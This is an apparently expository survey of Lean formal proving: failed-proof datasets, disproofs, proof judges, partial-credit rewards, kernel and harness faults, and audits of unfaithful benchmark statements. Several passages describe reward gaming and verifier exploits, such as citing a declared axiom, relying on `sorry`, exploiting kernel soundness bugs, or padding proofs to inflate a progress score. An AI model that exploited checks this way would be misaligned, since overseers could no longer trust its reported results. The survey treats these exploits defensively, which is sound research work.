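Most Lean proofs consist of tactics, which are commands that build a proof step by step. The example below is shortened from the *Tactics* chapter of Lean's official tutorial. Given two propositions, p and q, and a proof of each (hp and hq), it proves "p and q".

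```
theorem both (p q : Prop) (hp : p) (hq : q) : p ∧ q := by
  apply And.intro
  exact hp
  exact hq
```

At each point in a proof there is a goal state. Before the first tactic, it is

`p q : Prop, hp : p, hq : q ⊢ p ∧ q`

The available facts are to the left of the ⊢ symbol, and the goal is to the right. `apply And.intro` splits the goal into two smaller goals, p and q. `exact hp` closes the first because hp is a proof of p, and `exact hq` closes the second. Lean then assembles the steps into a complete proof, which the kernel checks.

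When a step fails, the compiler reports its position and an error message. If `exact hq` appears where `exact hp` should be, the error is a type mismatch, since `hq` proves q and the goal is p. If the last line is missing, the message lists q as an unsolved goal.

A failed compilation can have three quite different causes.

| Cause | Example | Error | Does a proof exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax slip | `exat hp` | Syntax error | Yes, one letter away |
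| Wrong step towards a true statement | `exact hq` for the goal p | Type mismatch | Yes |
| False statement | The same theorem without the hypothesis hq | q remains unsolved | No |

The error message may not distinguish a false statement from a bad proof of a true one. A proof that stops after `exact hp` leaves q unsolved whether the theorem omits hq and is false or includes hq and is true. Here a reader can see that hq would prove q, but in a realistic problem it may be very hard to tell whether the hypotheses are sufficient.

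A failed proof attempt can have a correct counterpart only if the statement is true, though nobody may have found that proof yet. If the statement is false, further attempts to prove it only waste computation.

### Disproofs as labels

If a prover fails a thousand times, the statement may be false or merely hard. A proof of the negation settles the question. For the false theorem above, it takes two lines:

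```
theorem both_false : ¬ (∀ (p q : Prop), p → p ∧ q) := by
  intro h
  exact (h True False trivial).2
```

The first line introduces the assumption h, that the claim holds for all p and q. The second line applies h to a true p and a false q, which gives "True and False", and then takes the second half, False, which is a contradiction.

*DeepSeek-Prover* (2024) used statements that a model had translated into Lean, many of them incorrectly. It searched for a proof of each statement and of its negation at the same time, and trained on whichever proofs it found, so even a badly translated statement could produce a correct training example.

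Whether a false statement can be refuted depends on how it is negated. In *DeepSeek-Prover*'s notation, the two searches are for Γ ⊢ P and Γ ⊢ ¬P, where Γ contains the hypotheses. The second can succeed only if P fails in every case that satisfies the hypotheses. The false theorem above fails only when q is false, so neither search could succeed on it. *FaithformBench* (2026) instead negates the whole statement, variables included, so one counterexample is enough to refute it. It gives a 7-billion-parameter prover two attempts at the statement and two at its negation, then labels the statement proved, refuted or inconclusive. With so few attempts, an "inconclusive" label may reflect the prover's limits more than any property of the statement.

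Other systems try disproofs more selectively. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025) tries to prove the negation only of statements it hasn't solved. *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) lets the prover switch to a disproof only if it has a concrete counterexample or a rigorous proof of the negation, and its instructions call "I cannot prove it, so it must be false" a fallacy. In *Maestro* (2026), a separate judge examines claimed disproofs and can certify one only if there is a compiled proof of the exact negation or a compiled counterexample.

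*Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) uses a language model to judge whether a formal statement is true, with instructions to look for counterexamples. This may be a useful filter, but the label is only a model's prediction. The instructions include a warning about Lean's conventions, such as 1/0 = 0, which can make a formal statement false when the ordinary version is true. Because of these conventions, a disproof refutes only the Lean statement, which may not match the informal problem.

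### APRIL: correct proofs with controlled damage

Wang and colleagues built the proof-repair dataset APRIL (February 2026) from three public datasets. They collected 56,090 proofs and kept the 39,492 that compiled in one fixed version of Lean. Nearly half of the proofs from one source, Herald, failed to compile, so proofs labeled "correct" in older datasets need rechecking. The remaining proofs range from machine-written ones averaging under 3 lines to human-written ones averaging 51.

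Four kinds of mutation produced the 260,125 failing proofs.

| Mutation | Method | Failing proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem | Replace one cited theorem with a related one from a search engine | 154,870 |
| Tactic | Replace one to three tactics with similar ones, such as `nlinarith` with `linarith` (both prove inequalities) | 62,150 |
| Line | Hide one line and ask a language model to supply it | 18,319 |
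| Multi-line | Hide everything after a random line, up to half the proof, and ask the model to finish | 24,786 |

For the line and multi-line mutations, the model tries to write correct code, so the errors are the model's own mistakes. For the others, a program makes the swap without checking whether it breaks the proof. For instance, changing `exact hp` to `apply hp` in the example above leaves a valid proof. Wang and colleagues therefore tried to compile every mutant and removed those that compiled.

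Since one theorem can have many mutants, a random split would put the same correct proof in both the training and test data. Wang and colleagues therefore assigned each theorem, with all its mutants, to either training or test. They also gave every theorem the same name, so that a model couldn't recognise a theorem by its name. The 1,835 failing proofs in the test data come from only 200 theorems, about nine each, so the results are less certain than they would be with 1,835 independent problems.

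Each model had one attempt at each repair, and a repair counted as successful if it compiled. The fine-tuned models in the table learned to write both an explanation and a corrected proof.

| Model | All | Theorem | Tactic | Line | Multi-line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of test failures | 1,835 | 1,093 | 398 | 200 | 144 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.1% | 0.5% | 1.8% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 27.4% | 26.8% | 39.7% | 16.0% | 13.2% |
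| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 15.5% | 12.7% | 19.6% | 20.0% | 19.4% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, fine-tuned | 34.6% | 36.8% | 41.7% | 18.5% | 20.8% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 26.8% | 23.0% | 34.2% | 28.5% | 32.6% |

Fine-tuning raised the repair rate of Qwen3-4B, a small general model, from almost zero to slightly above that of Goedel-Prover, a specialised prover eight times its size. The 0.6-point lead is about 11 repairs, and it depends on the mix of errors, because 81% of the test failures are theorem or tactic swaps. If the four kinds of error counted equally, the fine-tuned Qwen model would average 23.9% and Goedel-Prover 29.6%. Wang and colleagues note that people normally run Goedel-Prover with many attempts or rounds of revision.

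The results for the 8-billion-parameter prover are more worrying. Fine-tuning nearly tripled its accuracy on theorem swaps and doubled it on tactic swaps, but hardly changed its accuracy on errors a language model made while trying to be correct. The prover may have learned mainly to reverse a program's substitutions by finding the name that doesn't fit and replacing it with a similar one. Qwen3-4B did improve on these line and multi-line errors, but it started with very little skill in Lean.

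Qwen3-4B reached higher accuracy when trained only to repair proofs (31.2%) than when also trained to write explanations. But the explanations helped DeepSeek, which repaired 29% of the broken proofs when given the fine-tuned model's explanations, compared with 4% when given the original Qwen model's.

### FormalRewardBench: telling the two proofs apart

APRIL tests whether a model can repair a proof already identified as broken, while *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can tell which of two proofs is broken. The benchmark has 250 preference pairs based on olympiad-level problems, 50 for each of five methods of producing errors. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the flawed proofs for all five methods.

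| Kind of error | Starting material | What Claude wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal change | A correct proof | The same proof with one small change, such as `lt_trans h2 h1` for `lt_trans h1 h2` |
| Misleading comments | A prover's failed proof | Comments that justify the faulty steps |
| Python | The problem | A Python program instead of a Lean proof |
| Forced mistake | The theorem | A proof with a typical error, such as using 0 + n = n where n + 0 = n is needed |
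| Long proof | The theorem | An elaborate proof with many intermediate steps |

The incorrect Lean proofs had to parse as Lean code, fail Lean's type checker, and fail for a substantial reason, such as a type mismatch rather than an unexpected symbol. The prompt for long proofs doesn't ask for an error, so the errors in the long proofs that passed these three filters are presumably Claude's own mistakes.

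Lean never checked the Python programs, and some may compute the right answer. They are wrong only because the task requires a Lean proof, so a model can reject them without understanding any proof.

Ulusan and colleagues tested each model in two ways. In the first, the model scored each proof separately and succeeded if the correct proof got the higher score. In the second, it compared the two proofs directly and had to choose the correct one in both orders, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with success rates of 70.1% for separate scoring and 59.8% for direct comparison. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B reached 36.4% and 24.4%, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B reached 13.7% and 9.4%.

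The comparison results by kind of error are below. The last column leaves out the Python pairs.

| Model | Minimal | Comments | Python | Forced | Long | Average without Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46% | 52% | 72% | 50% | 60% | 52.0% |
| Selene-1-70B, a judge model | 44% | 44% | 96% | 18% | 20% | 31.5% |
| CompassJudger-14B, a judge model | 28% | 34% | 100% | 12% | 2% | 19.0% |
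| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 8% | 28% | 46% | 18% | 22% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 16% | 24% | 48% | 20% | 10% | 17.5% |

(Claude's five scores average 56.0%, not 59.8%. Both figures fit 140 correct choices, out of 250 pairs and 234 pairs respectively, so the published total probably omits 16 pairs. The 70.1% has the same problem, and would be 65.6% out of 250.)

Ulusan and colleagues conclude that models trained to judge text are much better at this task than specialised provers. Most of that advantage disappears when the Python pairs are excluded. CompassJudger-14B scores well above the larger Goedel prover with those pairs but about the same without them. Of the judges in the table, only Selene keeps a clear lead over the provers.

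The provers' low scores may not mean that they prefer wrong proofs. A tie counts as a failure, so a model that gave every proof the same score would get 0%. In direct comparisons, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B chose the correct proof 94.9% of the time when it came first and 9.8% when it came second, so it mostly chose the first proof regardless of which was correct. Ulusan and colleagues suggest that provers can't judge proofs because they have trained only on writing correct ones. Provers may also do badly because the test requires them to follow instructions and state a verdict, and Wang and colleagues observed that such models have lost much of their ability to write ordinary language.

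Claude wrote most of the incorrect proofs, while a DeepSeek prover wrote the correct ones, so style could also reveal which proofs are correct. The minimal changes largely avoid this problem, and Claude did worst on those errors.

### Failures from provers at work

A prover produces its own failed proofs when it runs. *OProver* (2026) describes a system that writes a proof and, if the proof fails, revises it using the compiler's messages. The system also retrieves similar verified proofs as a guide. Its dataset has 1.77 million statements, 6.86 million verified proofs and 280,000 repair examples. Each repair example has the statement, the retrieved proofs, the failed attempt and the compiler's messages as input, and the next attempt as output.

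These 280,000 examples come from 164,000 runs that needed at least one repair. A run ends as soon as Lean verifies a proof, so each run contains at most one success. At least 116,000 of the outputs must be revisions that also failed, whereas every output in APRIL compiles. Imitating a failed revision could still help if the revision fixes one error out of three, but it could equally teach the model to replace one error with another.

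The failures in *OProver* are errors that the current prover makes, and it produces new ones as it improves. A mutation program keeps making the same kinds of errors, including some that a good prover would never make, but its correct and incorrect proofs are nearly identical, so each pair isolates the error. Wang and colleagues tried to get both advantages by having one prover repair another's failures. They abandoned the method because the second prover usually wrote a new proof from scratch instead of correcting the failed one.

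They also tried asking a language model to introduce an "interesting" error, but it kept making the same few superficial changes. When they asked for specific well-known Lean mistakes, it often altered the theorem or rewrote unrelated lines, and many of its proofs still compiled. Lean can check whether a proof fails, but not whether its error is useful to learn from.

Failed proofs from the same prover can also differ greatly in how useful they are as starting points for repair. Liu, Yu and He (2026) tested this in *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving*. They took ten proofs of one theorem, all rejected by the kernel, and ran five separate repair attempts on each, with up to 32 revisions per attempt. Some usually needed only a few revisions, while others almost never led to a valid proof.

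### Credit for part of a proof

A formal proof usually earns a reward only if the whole proof is verified. *OProver* gives 0.8 for a verified proof, another 0.2 if its format is also correct, and 0 for everything else, including a proof whose only error is in the last line.

Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, take partial credit from Lean's own error reports. If the proof verifies, every tactic gets a score of 1. Otherwise, tactics before the first error get −0.05, and the tactic with the error and all later ones get −0.1. The advantage for a tactic is

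A_tactic = score − mean(r₁, …, r_G)

where the mean is the share of the group's proofs that verified. The training adds this to the ordinary GRPO advantage, but only on the first token of each tactic, which usually names the tactic and so determines what kind of step follows.

Suppose two of eight attempts verify, so the mean is 0.25. In a failed proof, the tactics before the error get −0.05 − 0.25 = −0.30, and the rest get −0.35. The ordinary advantage adds −0.58 to both, so the tactics before the error receive almost the same penalty as the rest. The difference matters more when all eight attempts fail, because the ordinary advantage is then zero. The tactics before the error get −0.05 and the rest get −0.10, so the group still provides some training signal.

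Partial credit produced small gains over the all-or-nothing reward. Kim and Yun trained two provers and tested each on two benchmarks, with 32 and with 64 attempts per problem. Across these eight comparisons, partial credit raised the share of problems solved by between 0 and 1.4 percentage points. The largest gain was from 55.7% to 57.1%, on the MiniF2F benchmark.

One of their tests casts doubt on the explanation. They trained a version that penalized every tactic in a failed proof equally, which removes all information about where the error was. With 32 attempts, this version solved 57.7% of MiniF2F, slightly more than the full method, but on ProofNet it solved 17.6% against the full method's 18.6%. At least on MiniF2F, much of the benefit may come from putting extra weight on the first token of each tactic.

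Lean also accepts tactics that are legal but don't lead to a proof. In an example from the Lean tutorial, the goal is 2 + 3 = 5, which `rfl` would prove immediately. The tactic `generalize 3 = x` replaces it with 2 + x = 5 for an unknown x, which can't be proved. Lean reports no error until a later tactic fails, so Kim and Yun's method would penalise that later tactic more than `generalize`.

*IneqAgent* (2026) scores unfinished proofs of inequalities by combining hand-made rules with a language model's rating of progress. The rule-based score depends on whether the text changed, whether Lean timed out and how many new intermediate claims the proof contains, and it can't exceed 0.95. A score like this may help guide a search, but training on it would reward the policy for padding its proofs with trivial claims.

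*Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (Ji, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a June 2026 dataset for grading proof ideas before anyone writes them in Lean. It pairs Lean goal states with proposed next steps in ordinary language. Experts scored about 2,200 of these steps from 1 to 5 for logic, clarity and relevance to the current goal. For example, a proposal to prove n × n > 0 with the Pythagorean theorem should score low for relevance.

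A language model normally outputs a whole number here, which loses the difference between 3.6 and 4.4. Ji and colleagues instead use the probabilities P(i) that the model assigns to the five possible scores:

E = Σ i · P(i), for i from 1 to 5

If a model assigns a probability of 0.4 to 3 and 0.6 to 4, the score is therefore 3.6. Ji and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model ranked a correct proposal above a flawed one 84.6% of the time. A model trained to output a single number directly did so 81.2% of the time, but with 400 test records the difference could be due to chance. Many of the flawed proposals were deliberately irrelevant or cited invented theorems, which makes them easier to spot than nearly correct ones. Ji and colleagues have not yet tested the scores in proof search or reinforcement learning, and they say the scores cannot replace Lean's kernel.

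### Why use a learned judge when the kernel decides?

There is little reason to use a learned judge on a complete Lean proof. Kim and Yun stopped each Lean check after 15 seconds, and no model in *FormalRewardBench* comes close to Lean's reliability. A learned judge could be useful for assessing an idea that isn't yet in Lean, which the kernel can't check, or for choosing between two failed proofs, since the kernel rejects both.

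*FormalRewardBench* doesn't test either case, because each of its pairs contains a proof that compiles. A judge that can't recognise a valid proof is probably also bad at ranking failures, but a judge that can recognise one may still rank failures badly. Ulusan and colleagues leave open whether a better score on their benchmark would lead to better training. Liu and colleagues' experiment suggests a more direct test, in which researchers collect failed proofs, measure how often each can be repaired, and ask the judge to predict the resulting order.

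A judge can also assess the quality of valid proofs. *ProofJudge* (2026) does this for contributions to Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. In one case, the initial proof compiled but reconstructed a result already in the library, and the final version replaced it with a single line. All the judges lowered the initial version's score after searching the library. Both proofs in such a preference pair are correct, so the kernel cannot determine which one is better.

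The harm from a judge's mistakes depends on how the judge is used. Liu and colleagues use one to decide whether a revised proof is more promising than the current one, but accept a final proof only if Lean verifies it. Their system solved 12.8 percentage points more problems than the average of its two models working alone with 32 attempts each, and used 21.9% fewer model calls. The system also combined the two models and repaired their proofs, so the judge accounts for only part of these gains. If the judge chooses badly, the search takes longer or fails, but Lean still rejects false proofs. If the judge's score were the training reward, the policy could learn to exploit its mistakes.

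## Formal proof: when a checked proof proves the wrong statement

A reward from Lean seems immune to the errors of answer checkers and model judges. The argument for this has three premises:

1. The kernel is sound, meaning that it accepts a proof only if the statement really follows from Lean's axioms.
2. The harness, the software that runs Lean on a model's output and assigns the reward, reports the kernel's verdict on the right statement.
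3. The formal statement is faithful, meaning that it says what the informal problem says.

If all three premises are true, every rewarded proof solves the problem. The first almost always holds, and careful engineering can ensure the second. The third often fails, and the kernel cannot detect when it does.

### Faults in the kernel and the harness

In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two faults that could make the kernel accept a proof of a false statement. Patrick Hulin found one of them with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), exploiting that fault required a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, where simpler attacks already existed.

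The other, more serious fault was a gap in how the kernel handled certain nested definitions. Ramana Kumar exploited it in a published "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. According to the developers' account, quoted by the forum user skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kumar had AI assistance and a fix followed one hour after the report. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) adds that the fault allowed a proof of any theorem and affected even the recommended strict checking tool. The independently written kernel nanoda did not have this fault, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both it and a separate fault in nanoda. Dataset builders can recheck their stored proofs with the corrected versions.

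A harness can fail even when the kernel works. If a problem file declares a statement as an axiom, a model can "prove" the statement by citing the axiom. The placeholder `sorry` creates a similar risk, because Lean lets later proofs use the unproved statement. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) recommends the command `proof_wanted` instead, which states a theorem without letting later proofs use it. It also describes a fault in Lean versions before 4.20.0 that let some theorems pass without an ordinary kernel check. At least three proofs reported for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this fault.

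Stricter harnesses keep the statement out of the solver's control. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends a tool named comparator for any proof that might be deceptive, including unreviewed proofs by AI. Someone trustworthy writes a challenge file containing the statements, and the solver submits proofs in a separate file. Comparator accepts a proof only if its statement and all the definitions it depends on match the challenge exactly, and it uses only permitted axioms. In comparator's strictest mode, several independently written kernels must accept the proof. It also builds the submitted code in a sandbox so that the code can't interfere with the check.

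None of this helps if the challenge file contains the wrong statement. *ProofGate* (Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu) therefore combines checks on axioms and forbidden tactics with a search for counterexamples and a score for how well the formal statement matches the problem.

### Three unfaithful statements

FormalMath, a benchmark of 5,560 Lean problems, includes one that asks for a proof that a set M is a proper subset of a set N. M contains every number of the form a² + 1, and N contains every number of the form b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. The formal version uses Lean's natural numbers, on which subtraction stops at zero. For b = 1, the result should be 1 − 4 + 5 = 2, but Lean evaluates 1 − 4 as 0 and gets 5.

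| | Ordinary arithmetic | Lean's natural numbers |
|---|---|---|
| M | 2, 5, 10, 17, … | 2, 5, 10, 17, … |
| N | 1, 2, 5, 10, … | 5, 10, 17, 26, … |
| Relation | M is a proper subset of N | N is a proper subset of M |

The formal statement is the opposite of what is true, so no proof of it can compile. A model that solves the original problem correctly will still fail.

A missing hypothesis can have the same effect. One problem in CombiBench, a benchmark of combinatorics problems, is to prove that if the midpoint of every pair among 997 points in the plane is coloured red, there are at least 1,991 red points. An early formal version didn't require the points to be different. If all 997 coincide, there is only one red point, so the statement is false. That version also counted each point as the midpoint of itself and itself. With distinct points, this would make the statement slightly easier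 to prove, because there would be at least 1,993 red points.

Contradictory hypotheses produce the opposite result, because anything follows from a contradiction. Another FormalMath problem concerns a sequence b₁, b₂, b₃, … in which, for every positive n, the terms b_d over all divisors d of n add up to 2ⁿ. Thus b₁ = 2, b₂ = 4 − 2 = 2 and b₃ = 8 − 2 = 6. The task is to prove that n always divides b_n. With the names changed, the formal version and a complete proof of it are:

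```
theorem divides (b : ℕ → ℕ)
    (hb : ∀ k, ∑ d ∈ k.divisors, b d = 2 ^ k) :
    ∀ k, k ∣ b k := by
  have h := hb 0
  simp at h
```

Ammanamanchi and colleagues list this problem because it doesn't exclude zero. In Lean, 0 has an empty list of divisors, so for k = 0 the hypothesis requires an empty sum, 0, to equal 2⁰ = 1. The first line of the proof extracts this claim, and the second simplifies it to a contradiction. The theorem is vacuous, meaning it is true only because its hypotheses can't all hold, so a proof that contains no number theory counts as a success.

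The same kind of fault can have different effects. Subtraction that stops at zero can also make a statement trivial, for instance if the task is to show that a difference is never negative. The effect depends on whether the formal statement is stronger or weaker than the problem. Omitting a hypothesis makes the statement stronger, so it becomes either false or harder to prove. Omitting a conclusion or adding a hypothesis makes it weaker, so a partial or empty solution may pass. For example, an Olympiad problem in miniF2F asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases of equality, but some formal versions require only the inequality.

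Even experts can misjudge the effect of omitting a condition. ProofNet's formal version of one linear algebra exercise omits the condition that a vector space is finite-dimensional. Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite this exercise and say that the theorem needs the condition, but the theorem also holds without it, because the axiom of choice, one of Lean's standard axioms, guarantees the required subspace in infinite dimensions too. The formal statement is more general than the exercise but still provable.

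A mistaken description of the world can cause the same problem as a mistranslation. *Algebraic World Model* (Pan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works out the rules of an unfamiliar game and then proves in Lean that a level cannot be won within a given number of actions. The kernel accepted its proofs in all six runs, but in two of them the system had learned the rules incorrectly, so the minimum number of actions it derived for winning was wrong for the real game.

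### Audits of Lean benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for faults in five widely used benchmarks: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. Most of their checkers find a risky pattern, such as division by x, and then try to prove that it is harmless, here by showing that x can't be zero. If the attempt fails, the checker reports a finding. Other checkers search for counterexamples, contradictory hypotheses and axioms. Across 13 versions of the five benchmarks, they reported 4,833 findings, of which 398 came with mechanical proof of a fault. (One sentence in the paper gives 399.)

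Dividing these counts by the roughly 10,000 problems would not give an error rate, because most findings are only warnings and one statement can trigger several. Some problems are also counted repeatedly, since seven of the 13 versions are of miniF2F. Two of those seven contain identical formal statements, so their 74 findings count twice. About half of the proven faults (199) are axioms in ProverBench, and they reflect how that benchmark was written more than how often translation goes wrong.

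The checkers also miss faults that require an understanding of the problem. On one version of ProofNet, they proved only five faults in 371 problems. *Ground False* (An, Min and colleagues, 2026) checked 367 ProofNet statements using Lean, a model judge and human review, and found that 104 (28%) were mathematically false and another 100 (27%) were unfaithful but not false. The audits may have used different versions of ProofNet, but a mechanical search clearly finds only a small part of what is wrong. In six other benchmarks, 4.8% to 60.0% of statements were unfaithful, a range the paper attributes mainly to how carefully people had curated each benchmark.

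Language models can help find such faults, but they raise many false alarms. Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to look for six kinds of error in 92 problems. It caught 91% of the labelled errors, but only 24% of the errors it flagged were real.

Faulty statements can lower or raise a prover's score. If 28% of ProofNet's statements are false, even a perfect prover can't score above 72%. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two provers on 20 unprovable statements before and after correcting them. Neither prover solved any of the originals, but after the corrections DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. By contrast, repairing ProofNet statements that were too weak lowered the pass rates of the provers the team tested.

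False statements lower a prover's score and vacuous ones raise it, so the two effects can cancel out. Suppose a benchmark has 80 sound statements, 10 false ones and 10 vacuous ones, and a prover solves half of the sound statements and all of the vacuous ones. It scores 40 + 10 = 50 out of 100, which matches its 50% success rate on the sound statements. But a fifth of the individual results are meaningless, and a training run uses the individual results as rewards.

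### Labelling translations with model judges

Researchers collect both faithful and unfaithful translations to train and test the systems that write or judge them. ProofNetVerif, from *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024), has 3,752 model-written translations, each paired with a reference translation. People labelled 1,142 of the model-written ones equivalent to the original problem. *FaithformBench* has 102,272 translations of individual reasoning steps, half of them from steps that a language model had altered. A faithful translation of a wrong step should be false, so whether Lean can prove a translation doesn't by itself show whether it is faithful.

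The simplest way to label the two statements is to ask a language model to compare them. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues did this for 227 statements from university textbooks in *Beyond Compilation* (2026). They accepted a translation if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it at least 9 out of 10. Human reviewers assessed 59 outputs from a separate system and agreed with 44 of the 46 acceptances and 10 of the 13 rejections, so the models' acceptances were more reliable than their rejections.

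Compilation alone is a poor substitute for the judges' comparison, especially when a model can revise in response to error messages. The model can remove an error by changing what the statement says. Without tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that compiled, and the judges accepted 45 of them. With compiler feedback, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127. The feedback therefore added 82 accepted translations, but also 67 that compiled and failed the comparison.

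Rejections become less informative as translators improve. Let e be the share of compiling translations that are unfaithful, m the share of unfaithful ones that the judge accepts, and f the share of faithful ones that it rejects. The share of rejected translations that really are unfaithful is

e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)

With m = f = 10%, 79% of rejected translations are wrong if the translator makes errors 30% of the time, but only 8% are wrong if it makes them 1% of the time. Zhang and colleagues saw this pattern with two newer translators, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 of these models' translations that had compiled, and a review by two later models classified only four as translation errors. One reviewer, Opus 5.5, had written some of the translations, but in nine cases Lean proved, independently of any reviewer, that two translations with different grades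 were equivalent. A builder who stores a strong translator's rejected work as incorrect examples may therefore be storing mostly correct ones.

Retrying until a judge accepts a translation gives the judge more chances to accept a wrong one. *CriticLean* (2025) generates up to 200 translations of a problem until one compiles and satisfies a trained critic, which is 84.0% accurate. The hardest problems give the critic the most chances to accept a mistake, as with repeated attempts to match an answer key, although 47.2% of 500 problems ended without an accepted translation. *MathAtlas* (2026) reports that the same critic did well on two labelled sets but noticeably worse on a third, where GPT-5.2 did better.

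In back-translation, one model translates the Lean statement into English without seeing the original problem, and a second model compares the English with the problem. Because the first model hasn't seen the problem, it can't correct the translation to match it. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, also remove comments from the code, because a comment may describe what the author meant rather than the statement in the code. Both models can still overlook the consequences of an accurate translation, such as a contradiction between two hypotheses.

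### Testing translations mechanically

When a trusted formal statement already exists, Lean can check whether a new translation is equivalent to it, using proofs that each implies the other. The test has to restrict those proofs, because any two proven theorems imply each other. Without a restriction, 1 + 1 = 2 would count as a translation of Fermat's Last Theorem. Zhang and colleagues therefore check that each proof uses the statement it starts from. Failure to find a proof still doesn't show that two statements differ. Of 183 pairs of accepted translations, their test certified 113 as equivalent and left 70 unresolved.

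*SHADOWBENCH* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) breaks the trusted statement into smaller theorems called shadows. If the statement says that A implies both B₁ and B₂, the shadows can be "A implies B₁" and "A implies B₂". A translation must imply each shadow, and the shadows together must imply the translation. A translation that omits B₂ fails to imply the second shadow, and if a translation adds another conclusion, the shadows fail to imply that translation.

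The benchmark has 178 problems at postgraduate and research level. The best system produced a statement and proof that compiled for 61.8% of them, but only 11.2% passed the shadow test. Experts labelled the compiling outputs from six system configurations, so the methods can be compared.

| Method | Accepted translations that were faithful | Faithful translations accepted | Agreement with experts |
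|---|---|---|---|
| Compilation | 17.8% | 100% | 17.8% |
| Majority vote of three model judges | 23.5% | 9.3% | 78.5% |
| Equivalence with one reference statement | 40.0% | 18.6% | 80.6% |
| Shadows | 100% | 93.0% | 98.8% |

Only 17.8% of these outputs were faithful, so a method that rejected everything would agree with the experts about 82% of the time, more often than the model judges did. The judges did poorly here, unlike in *Beyond Compilation*, probably because these problems are longer and need several supporting definitions. Preparing the shadows took about ten minutes per problem, but it requires a correct formal statement. Han and colleagues withdrew one topology problem after finding an error in its formal statement.

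Numerical tests need no reference statement. Mei and Douglas convert a Lean formula into a Python calculation, choose points from its stated domain and compare the two sides. In one case, a textbook statement claimed that a single constant C bounds the error of a certain approximation for every m and every z with |z| ≤ 1. For the function eᶻ with m = 1, the claim becomes

|z| ≤ C|z|²

so C must be at least 1/|z|, which no constant can satisfy as z approaches zero. The Lean translation was faithful, and every model judge accepted it, but the textbook statement was false. A numerical test can also miss errors. If the formal statement covers too small a domain, every sampled point may satisfy it.

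Another test is to try to prove different answers to the same question. If Lean accepts a proof of a wrong answer, the formal statement must be faulty. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) had two provers try several answers and flagged 5.4% of the translations from three systems as unfaithful. Lean accepted a candidate answer for only 45.8% of the statements, so the method may have missed many faults.

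To detect vacuous statements, Mei and Douglas replace the goal of a finished proof with a meaningless symbol and compile the proof again. If it still compiles, it never depended on the goal, and the hypotheses are probably contradictory. The two-line proof about divisors would fail this test because it works for any goal. But the test checks one proof rather than the statement, so a vacuous statement would pass if a prover happened to derive the intended conclusion without using the contradiction.

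Mei and Douglas added this check after all their other checks missed a contradiction in a theorem's assumptions. The theorem, about the zeros of a special function, assumed a list of all the zeros in one region, ordered by increasing real part. The source orders them by absolute value. The assumed list cannot exist because the region contains zeros with arbitrarily small positive real parts, so no zero can come first, just as there is no smallest positive fraction. The statement passed the back-translation check for faithfulness, and its proof compiled.

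### What stricter checks accept and discard

Mei and Douglas combined direct judging, back-translation, numerical tests and vacuity checks, and flagged a statement if any of these methods found a problem. They tested the combination on 471 statements about special functions (182 labelled correct and 289 incorrect) and on two existing datasets. Each cell below gives the share of accepted statements that were incorrect, followed by the share of correct statements that the combination flagged.

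| Method | Their own set | *Beyond Compilation* | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined checks | 4.8% / 45.1% | 1.9% / 38.4% | 9.2% / 14.7% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 15.7% / 17.6% | 4.4% / 11.4% | 14.8% / 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 31.0% / 12.1% | 9.2% / 3.3% | 21.4% / 0.6% |
| LeanScorer, which judges a statement part by part | 10.8% / 54.4% | 4.0% / 31.4% | 12.6% / 27.6% |

The combined checks had the lowest error rate among accepted statements on every dataset, but they also flagged nearly half of the correct statements in Mei and Douglas's own dataset. Mei and Douglas consider this acceptable because other agents can review the flagged statements.

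Whether the stricter combined checks are worth using depends on how many statements are wrong to begin with. On the paper's own set, the combined checks accepted 5 of 289 incorrect statements, and GPT-5.5 accepted 28. If the same rates held for a translator that was right 95% of the time, about 0.2% of the statements accepted by the combined checks would be wrong, compared with about 0.6% for GPT-5.5. To get that small reduction in error, the combined checks would discard 45% of the correct statements, while GPT-5.5 would discard 18%. That may suit a permanent mathematical library better than a training set, particularly if the discarded statements are the less conventional ones.

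The labels in these tests are also imperfect. Expert review of the flagged statements found 61 defects among *Beyond Compilation* items labelled correct, and two among such items in ProofNet. In RLM25, a collection of 617 statements from research projects, reviewers found 205 defects and 149 false alarms. (RLM25 has no labels, so Mei and Douglas had assumed that all its statements were correct.)

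The combined checks flagged 93 of the 245 supposedly correct statements in *Beyond Compilation* (38%), but only 35 of those flags were false alarms. The other 58 statements were defective, and excluding them lowers the share of correct statements flagged to about 19%.

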